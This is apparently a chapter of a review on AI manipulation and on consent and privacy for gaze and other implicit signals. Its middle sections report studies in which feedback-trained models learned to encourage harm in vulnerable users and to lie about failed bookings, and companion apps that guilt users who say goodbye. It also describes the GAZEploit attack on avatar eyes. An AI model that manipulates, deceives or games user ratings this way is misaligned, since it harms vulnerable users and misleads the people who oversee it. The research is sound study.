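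Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Some AI researchers use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them. But nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though people usually notice them.

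Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. His account covers guilt trips but doesn't explain what deception and exploiting a weakness have in common. Noggle argues that both lead people into a mistake, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or a choice against their better judgment.

The accounts classify the three cases differently:

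| Case | Bypasses reason? | Covert? | Exploits a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down for a confused user | No, it gives them time to think | Yes, if they don't know that a camera is reading their face | No |
| Repeating an offer to a hesitant user | Partly, since repetition adds no new reason | The offer is open, but the reason for its timing is hidden | Depends on why they hesitated |
| Finding words that keep a lonely user | Largely, if the words work through guilt | The plea is open, but the reason for choosing those words is hidden | Yes |

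Covertness alone is a poor test of manipulation, because under it the mortgage assistant could count as manipulative just for speaking slowly, which arguably doesn't steer the user toward any decision. The assistant would be steering the user if it slowed down for the benefits of the mortgage and hurried through the fees.

Whether a shopping assistant's response to a pause is manipulative depends on why the shopper is hesitating, which the assistant can't tell from the pause. Mentioning the return policy helps a shopper who can't find it, but another offer exploits the fatigue of one who is tired of saying no. Asking what the shopper would like to know is easier to defend than repeating the offer.

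A useful test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the system explained it. A system can say "I slowed down because you looked confused" and the slower pace will still help. If it admitted "I said I would miss you because that keeps lonely people here," the appeal would probably stop working.

Two experiments suggest that disclosure weakens some kinds of influence more than others. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and disclosing its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people warned that it would try to persuade them, about 2 points less than among people who weren't warned, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the facts and counterarguments weakened the effect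 much more clearly. Disclosure should weaken good reasons less than it weakens tricks. But a guilt trip can work even on someone who recognizes it, so the fact that an influence still works after disclosure doesn't prove that it is harmless.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A developer doesn't have to program a system to exploit vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues, whose experiments on user feedback the previous section mentioned, showed that training can produce this behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its answers. They trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process. The experiments covered four settings:

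- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings for support. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to try it.
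- **Politics.** The model could infer users' opinions from their questions, and learned to agree even with extreme ones.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, but every user in these runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly rated sound advice highly and a minority who rated harmful support highly. Background notes described the minority as, for example, dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes didn't say that these users were gullible.

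A model can get higher ratings by targeting vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate harmful answers +1 and sound ones −1, while everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that harms only the vulnerable users averages 1. The gain is small, but the ratings don't penalize the targeting.

Average scores also make this harm hard to see. Suppose a safety test scores harmful answers as 1 and others as 0. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that harms all of them and no one else scores only 0.02. It may score even lower on a standard test, because the questions don't include the cues that trigger the behavior. On the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks in the study, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

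The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even at up to 75% of the training data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better, though none of the several versions of its instructions was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from traveling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

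These results depend on simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers wrote. In the advice setting, users who tried the harmful activity had a good experience, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. A note about someone's character is also a much clearer cue than a pause or a change in typing speed. The experiments show that a model can learn to pick out vulnerable users if those users rate harmful responses highly and some cue identifies them. They don't measure how often real users meet both conditions.

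Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested manipulation more directly. In that study, 233 people rated four options in everyday scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option.

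Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in the published version of the study, giving AI advisers a hidden instruction raised participants' odds of preferring an inferior option roughly 5 to 8 times. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. In the purchase scenarios, 79–87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A thumbs-up would have been poor evidence of good advice. But the researchers told these advisers what to promote, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn from real users whom to manipulate.

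### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

A companion app can act on a typed goodbye, but people don't always send one. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that people said goodbye in 23% of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

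De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion app and then said goodbye, repeating this 200 times with each of six popular apps. Across five of them, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never did, so the share across all six was 31%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the cases, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might make some of these remarks, but in others the companion said it needed the user or described physically holding them back.

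The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, sent a prewritten goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further time in the chat | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Plea not to leave a companion that exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
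| Offer to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The last reply produced about 16 times as many messages as the neutral one, but it kept people only 82 seconds longer. In a second experiment, it made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. Among 250 people in the first experiment who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they were leaving. A company that measured only session length would have counted these conversations as successes.

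Complaints might not reveal the problem either. When 1,137 other people read the replies, the plea and the grab made them more inclined to quit the app, but the offer to say one more thing did not. That offer, the most effective tactic, was therefore among the least likely to provoke a backlash, although readers rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

The participants were paid to chat with a stranger and told when to say goodbye. Someone who has confided in a companion for months may find a plea to stay much harder to ignore, or may have learned to ignore it. De Freitas and colleagues found no difference between chats of 5 and 15 minutes, but neither is long enough for an attachment to form.

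### Whether manipulation needs intent

De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the apps' replies came from training, developers' instructions or something else. If nobody intended an app to make users feel guilty, it is debatable whether the app manipulates them.

One argument for requiring intent is that everything in a person's surroundings influences them, and accidental influence seems different from manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, note that intent separates purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation. They quote a definition under which a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behavior affects an objective. This definition doesn't require consciousness, but it is hard to apply. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model reason before answering,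 it usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, but that reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

The opposing argument is that people can manipulate others without consciously planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to inattentive relatives. The gifts make them feel guilty, and seem designed to, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that the intent needed for manipulation can be as little as wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it. Strictly requiring intent would also reward developers for not investigating what their systems have learned.

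*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four separate dimensions, so a system can score high on one and low on another. Michael Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's indifference to whether the influence reveals good reasons to the person. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to the designers or, as in negligence law, asking whether the harm was foreseeable.

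Foreseeability seems the most useful standard for deciding who is responsible. A company that trains a companion app to lengthen conversations can foresee that the app may learn to interfere when users try to say goodbye, and can test for this before release. It has a duty to do so whether or not the model has intentions. The law may still require intent for some purposes. The next section covers legal bans.

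### Changing what a person wants

The companion apps delayed people who still wanted to leave. A system can also change what people want and then satisfy the new preference, so they no longer object. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

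In their example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want them, and seeing them is worth −100 to him. But they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total after n exposures is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

which is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start. Clicks and watch time pose this risk because they record what people want at each moment, including after the system has changed them.

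Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what a system should maximize when preferences can change:

| Standard | What the system maximizes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | It rewards converting Bob |
| Final | Everything that happened, by the person's preferences at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
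| Initial | Everything that happens, by the person's preferences at the start | It can lock in views the person would have outgrown, or lead them into a life they will hate |
| Natural shifts | Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time satisfaction, provided preferences develop as they would have without the system | It may rule out nearly everything useful |
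| Myopic | Satisfaction at the next step only | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once, and the system can't plan ahead |
| Privileged | Satisfaction by one set of preferences considered correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | An outcome that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as having no system | When the versions disagree, doing nothing may be the only option |

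The objection to using initial preferences is the least obvious. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

A person's considered interest is what they would endorse on reflection. Using it as the standard resembles using the privileged standard and faces the same objection. People may also reach different conclusions depending on who helps them reflect. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard will work in every case, but note that people help each other acceptably without one.

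The standard of unambiguous improvement is more practical when doing nothing does little harm. A therapy chatbot that never influenced anyone would be useless, but a companion app can say goodbye without depriving the user of anything they value. If a user who wants to leave would object to a tactic for keeping them there, and would approve of it only after becoming dependent on the app, the app shouldn't use it.

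### How strong the influence is

Covert political persuasion appears to be weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

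Under the covert-influence account, then, the method that had almost no effect counts as manipulation, while the open conversation that worked does not. The open conversation may have offered good arguments, so its success doesn't make it manipulative, but the comparison does show that secrecy is a poor measure of how strongly a method influences people. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the political risk. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise finds no evidence that the strong effects measured in experiments occur outside them.

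This is reassuring about politics but less informative about shopping or loneliness. The covert chatbot had to wait for an economic policy to come up, and many people already have opinions on such policies. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people asked for advice about options that were new to them, and the adviser supplied much of what they knew about those options. An adviser with a hidden objective moved them by as much as 38 points, though the decisions were hypothetical.

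### Whether live signals would make it stronger

None of these persuasion experiments gave the chatbot the user's gaze, facial expressions or pauses, so they can't show how much such signals would add. Evidence on other kinds of adaptation is mixed. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring messages to the person nor letting them interact with the AI was much more persuasive than one generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a fixed message, and more than a third of the effect of conversation remained after a month. But a conversation gives the AI more chances to present arguments, so the gain may have little to do with adapting to the person. Using people's gaze to time when they had to choose, the closest test of a live signal, shifted their moral choices by perhaps two to four points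 at most.

Detecting hesitation may still help a seller somewhat. In the drift-diffusion model with a = 1, suppose that repeating an offer adds 0.2 to how much better buying seems than not buying. The chance of buying rises from 50% to 60% for someone who is indifferent, but only from 1.8% to 2.7% for someone who prefers not to buy by 2. A seller who can detect hesitation could save the repeated offer for people it is likely to sway.

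Some people hesitate because they are nearly indifferent, and they lose little if a system persuades them. Others hesitate because they are missing an important fact, can't afford the item or are too tired to keep refusing. A system that treats every pause as an opportunity to persuade will also push this second group.

An experiment could measure how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on responding to live signals. Two groups would use the same persuasive chatbot, which would time its appeals to the user's own pauses in one group and to moments copied from another user's session in the other. Both groups would receive the same number of appeals, so a difference in how many people changed their minds would show how much the timing mattered.

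## Consent and privacy when behavior is recorded

A shopper can close the window when an assistant repeats an offer, but may not know that their own pause prompted it. Companies usually handle this kind of problem with consent. They ask permission to record someone, and the person agrees or refuses. For consent to count, it normally has to be:

- informed, so the person knows what they are agreeing to
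- voluntary, so they can refuse without serious loss
- specific, so agreeing to one use doesn't permit others
- revocable, so they can change their mind

There is a strong argument that permission to read implicit signals fails the conditions for valid consent, though each of its claims is only partly true and counts against some uses of a signal much more than others. The argument is that people can't foresee what their gaze reveals, so their permission is neither informed nor specific. It also holds that they can't withdraw permission because they can't easily stop producing the signal, and that their choice isn't voluntary because they may lose a service by refusing.

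### Forgetting the eye tracker

People who have agreed to eye tracking can still be unaware that a system is responding to their gaze. In the two-cup experiment, Aronson and Admoni's participants filled out a consent form and set up the eye tracker themselves, yet 8 of the 12 said they hadn't noticed any system responding to their gaze. Two others wrongly picked the joystick-only version, one recognized only one of the two versions that used gaze, and one identified both correctly. Several had forgotten about the eye tracker or assumed it was only recording.

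Nothing sensitive was at stake, and 12 people is a small sample. But if people forget an eye tracker they have just installed, they are unlikely to stay aware of recording they agreed to months ago by ticking a box. Researchers sometimes hide the use of gaze to keep it natural, as in the page-turning experiment with the Pepper robot. But most of the 12 participants here seem to have looked around naturally after agreeing to eye tracking, so telling people in advance doesn't necessarily spoil the signal.

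### What gaze data can disclose

Most people would guess that looking at a cup suggests an interest in it. Fewer would guess what else an eye tracker records. Many also measure pupil size, blinking and how far the eyelids are open, and film the iris and the skin around the eye. The evidence for what this data can disclose varies a great deal:

| Inference | What researchers have found | How well established |
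|---|---|---|
| Identity | Software identified people with 96.6% accuracy from their eye movements while they watched videos in a virtual reality headset, in a group of over 400 | Demonstrated within a known group, which is easier than finding one person among millions |
| Sleepiness and intoxication | Blinks, eyelids and the speed of eye movements change measurably | Demonstrated, in some cases outside the laboratory |
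| Interests | Gaze helps to predict which of several visible items a person will choose | Demonstrated for the next choice, weaker for lasting tastes |
| Emotion | Pupil size and blinking change with strong feelings | Partly demonstrated, but pain, noise and changes in lighting also affect the pupils |
| Health | People with conditions such as Parkinson's disease or schizophrenia move their eyes differently on average | Demonstrated for groups, mostly in laboratories |
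| Personality and future illness | Gaze during everyday tasks is related to some personality traits, and biases in attention predicted depression scores more than two years later | Speculative as a way to judge individuals |

A signal can differ between groups and still be too weak to diagnose individuals. Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and software flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability that someone has the condition from 1% to about 8%, so 11 of every 12 people flagged don't have it. An insurer might still find it profitable to charge all 12 more. Weak inferences can therefore harm people too, and someone who agreed to eye tracking because they had nothing to hide would not have expected that harm.

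Gaze can also reveal more when a system combines it with other data. *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that sees a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and infers that someone has diabetes. The person may have been happy for the robot to see the kitchen, but not to infer a medical condition from it.

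Consent can't require people to foresee everything. Patients agree to operations without understanding much physiology, because a surgeon can tell them the main risks. But nobody can list in advance everything that a stored gaze recording might reveal, because better methods can draw new inferences from it years later. The inability to foresee what gaze reveals is therefore a strong argument against keeping recordings, but a weak one against a robot that uses a glance to choose a cup and then discards the gaze data.

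### Stopping and refusing

People can choose where to look, but doing so constantly is tiring, and they can't choose their pupil size. Dwell time and response time are even harder to withhold, because using an app always takes time. But a person who can't stop producing a signal may still be able to stop a system from recording it, for example by taking off a headset. This is harder when someone else controls the camera, as in a shop or an office.

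Withdrawing consent is hard once a company has trained a model on a recording, because deleting the recording doesn't change the model.

How much a person loses by refusing to be recorded depends on the alternatives. Someone who can use a joystick loses little by turning off gaze assistance. An employee whose job requires a headset may have no real choice. The same is true of a person who can move only their eyes, because eye tracking may be their only way to write a message or steer a robot arm without help.

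That last case is also the best reply to the argument. Banning gaze reading because nobody can properly consent to it would take control away from the people who have the least. Even Tech Policy Press, which warns that companies want to use eye tracking for advertising and to monitor attention, acknowledges its benefits for accessibility. Reading signals also saves other users some effort, for example when a robot starts to move before the user has steered it.

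These benefits justify acting on a signal, but a company can provide them without keeping the recordings or using them for advertising. If disabled users have to accept storage and advertising to get a working robot arm, consent is least voluntary for the people the technology helps most.

Training is a harder case because it can benefit the same people. Eye trackers work worse for users with drooping eyelids or strabismus, and developers need recordings from such users to fix that. *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025), on ethics in eye-tracking research, points out that the field has mostly treated privacy as control over one's data, and that fair sampling of participants is also an ethical concern. A developer can address both concerns by asking for training data separately and making sure the arm works just as well for people who say no.

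### Hiding gaze from apps

Wearers of Apple's Vision Pro headset can navigate menus with their eyes. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the headset doesn't share eye input with apps, websites or Apple, and the eye measurements it takes during setup stay on the device. An app learns what wearers select by tapping their fingers together, but not what they looked at without selecting. AppleInsider quotes Apple's reason, that what people look at, and for how long, "may reveal our thought process".

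If a device processes gaze locally and sends apps only the user's deliberate commands, a shopping app learns that someone opened a page about a coat, but not that they kept glancing at the price. The app can still measure how long the page stayed open, which is also an implicit signal. Local processing also doesn't limit what the device's own software does with gaze data. The operating system could use it to time its own offers without sending any data off the device.

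Google leaves more of the decision to the user. Apps can request eye-tracking data on headsets that run Google's Android XR operating system. *Understand permissions for XR*, Google's guide, lists separate permissions for coarse tracking, which can be used to animate an avatar, and fine tracking, which is for selection and interaction. Android classifies both permissions as "dangerous", so an app has to ask the user for them while it is running. This approach makes more kinds of app possible, including some that would help disabled users, but it depends on people understanding what they agree to. "Coarse" describes the precision of the data, but a user could easily think it means the data reveals little.

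### Reading typed text from an avatar's eyes

Even Apple's stricter design had a leak. In video calls, the Vision Pro shows other people a lifelike avatar called a Persona, whose eyes move with the wearer's. The wearer can also type by looking at the keys of a virtual keyboard. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *GAZEploit*, combined these two facts in an attack that needs only a video of the avatar:

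1. Software estimates from each frame how open the eyes are and where they point.
2. A neural network uses these measurements to recognize when the person is typing.
3. The software maps the gaze directions onto a keyboard and ranks the most likely keys.

The researchers recorded 30 people in Zoom meetings. The correct key was among the software's first five guesses 92% of the time for messages, 77% for passwords and 73% for numeric passcodes. These rates are for individual keys, and whole passwords are much harder to recover. If the errors were independent, the right character would be among the five guesses at every position in only about 12% of eight-character passwords (0.77^8), and the attacker would still have 5^8, or about 390,000, combinations to try. That is still far fewer than the quadrillions of possible passwords. Messages are easier to recover because an attacker can use context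 to work out the missing characters.

The attack also worked better as people got used to typing with their eyes, so experienced users would be more exposed. Wearers had little chance of noticing the risk, because another window could cover the small green dot that showed an app was using the virtual camera.

Wang and colleagues suggested shuffling the keyboard, making the indicator permanent or switching off the avatar while people enter passwords. Apple adopted a broader version of the last idea. According to MacRumors (2024), the researchers told Apple about the problem in April 2024, and Apple released an update in July that suspends the Persona whenever the virtual keyboard is active. This removes the view that the attack relied on, but the general problem remains that hiding gaze data from apps doesn't help if another feature displays it.

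### Google's smart glasses

Google announced privacy protections for its new smart glasses on November 12, 2026, ahead of their launch on December 10. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes these protections, which concern the outward-facing camera and the microphones. A light shows when the wearer is taking photos or video, and the glasses should stop recording if someone covers the light. When the wearer asks the assistant Gemini about a scene, the glasses should remove bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google also does not use these images for AI training or ad targeting.

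Neither this account nor KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* mentions eye tracking, probably because these glasses don't track the wearer's eyes. The announced protections therefore don't show how Google would treat gaze data from glasses that do. However, the camera records roughly what the wearer is facing, which is a crude substitute for gaze. The promise not to train on images shared with Gemini is therefore relevant to implicit signals, although it doesn't mention them.

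A recording light would be little use for gaze tracking, because it faces bystanders and the glasses track the wearer's eyes. Bystanders who notice the light may still have no choice about being recorded. Juston Payne, who works on the glasses at Google, told CNN that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because people don't know what to do next.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, including subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. This ban applies only if the choice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

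The ban applies whether a system is meant to distort behavior or only has that effect, so a company can't escape it just by showing that it didn't intend the result. The harm requirement excludes many more cases. A companion app that delays a user's goodbye by a minute probably doesn't cause significant harm, while one that draws a vulnerable user into dependence might.

The EU AI Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines broadly enough to include behavior. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 count facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of written text. They allow a school to track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, since this doesn't infer emotions. The ban also doesn't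 cover software that detects a sleepy driver, because the Act doesn't treat tiredness as an emotion.

The EU AI Act protects customers less than employees and students. A shop may use AI to infer customers' emotions, but since August 2026 it has generally had to tell them. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring intentions from biometric data, so the duty to tell people might apply to a company whose robot uses a visitor's gaze to infer which cup they want.

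The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any data about an identifiable person, and its conditions for consent closely match the four above. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. A company may be able to log dwell time by claiming a "legitimate interest" instead, though separate rules on cookies and similar tools can still require consent. The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when a company uses it to identify someone. It also gives extra protection to health data, and the EU's highest court has ruled that data can qualify if it reveals such sensitive facts indirectly.

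The United States has no comparable federal law, and state laws differ. Illinois requires written permission before a company collects a scan of someone's iris, retina or face geometry, and lets people sue over violations, but its law doesn't list gaze. Washington's health-data law is broader and covers behavioral measurements that identify a person, as well as health information that a company infers from other data. California treats browsing and interaction records as personal information, which people can ask larger companies to delete.

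Several states have also passed laws on neural data. California's covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, and Montana's excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation. Colorado's applies only to data used for identification, and Connecticut's only to measurements of the central nervous system. Some of these laws could cover a robot that infers a user's intent from scalp electrodes, but they generally would not cover one that infers it from a camera pointed at the eyes.

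| Rule | Gaze | Hesitation | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, harmful manipulation | Covered if the other conditions hold | Same | Same |
| AI Act, emotions at work and school | Covered if used to infer emotion | Typing rhythm and body movement covered, a delay before a click unclear | Probably not covered |
| GDPR, basic rules | Covered if linked to a person | Same | Same |
| GDPR, stricter rules | Covered if used to identify someone or if it reveals health or similar facts | Same, but rarely applies | Same, but rarely applies |
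| Illinois biometric law | Only if the tracker scans the iris, retina or face geometry | Not covered | Not covered |
| State neural data laws | Generally not covered when a camera records it | Not covered when a clock records it | Not covered |

Strong privacy protection depends mostly on how a company measures a signal and whether it uses the signal to identify someone. An assistant can time a shopper's pauses with just a clock to find out when they are tired of refusing, and the stricter rules mostly don't apply to it.

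### What meaningful consent could require

A single "I agree" usually covers uses that carry very different risks. Splitting it into three questions would address much of the argument against consent:

| Permission | Example | If the person later says no |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the signal now | The mortgage assistant slows down when the user looks confused | It stops at once, and nothing remains |
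| Store the signal | It keeps a record of which parts confused the user | The company deletes the record |
| Train on the signal | The company uses the record to improve the assistant for everyone | The company can leave the data out next time, but the existing model is hard to change |

Permission to use a signal in the moment is the easiest to revoke, permission to store it is harder, and permission to train on it is the hardest. A sensible default is therefore to ask for each one separately and leave storage and training off. Refusing either should not disable immediate use. An assistant may need to remember a few seconds of gaze to be useful, but it doesn't need to store them long-term.

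If every app asks three consent questions, people will start to agree without reading them, as many already do with cookie notices. Limits that apply to everyone would work better than consent for uses that few people would knowingly accept, such as selling inferences about health to insurers. Apps could then ask for consent only on choices where people differ.

A visible indicator helps only if people notice it at the right time. They stop noticing a light that is always on, perhaps quickly, as the participants who forgot about their eye tracker did. The system could instead show what it has inferred just before it acts. A robot could shine a light on the left cup before reaching for it, which tells the user that the robot is reading their gaze and which cup it has concluded they want.

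The user also needs a way to reverse the conclusion. A button that cancels the current guess and turns off gaze input for the rest of the task would have returned control to the participants in the two-cup experiment whose gaze had misled the robot. For longer-lasting inferences, such as "interested in baby clothes", users need a list they can inspect. They should be able to delete correct entries as well as wrong ones, because an accurate inference can be more intrusive than a wrong one.

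Zhang and colleagues propose that a robot learn which inferences a person minds. It would choose actions by

benefit to the task − λ × privacy cost

where the cost depends on what the robot infers as well as on what it does, and λ is how much the person cares about privacy. Suppose that suggesting a low-sugar recipe is worth 0.4, and inferring diabetes in order to suggest it has a cost of 1. A robot would make the suggestion to someone with a λ of 0.2, for a total of 0.2, but not to someone with a λ of 0.6, for whom the total is −0.2.

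The robot would learn these values from remarks such as "That's private", and from implicit signals such as lowering one's voice or turning the robot away. This is a proposal without experiments. The robot would have to keep interpreting people's behavior to learn that they don't want it interpreted, and it may find out that an inference was unwelcome only after making it. A robot that starts with a high λ and lowers it when people invite more help would make fewer of these mistakes.

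In shared homes, one person's permission exposes others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants a robot to monitor a room and a teenager who wants privacy. Showing inferences can also reveal them to the wrong person, as when the robot suggests the low-sugar recipe in front of guests. If the inferences are sensitive, only the person they describe should be able to see the list, even if someone else owns the robot.
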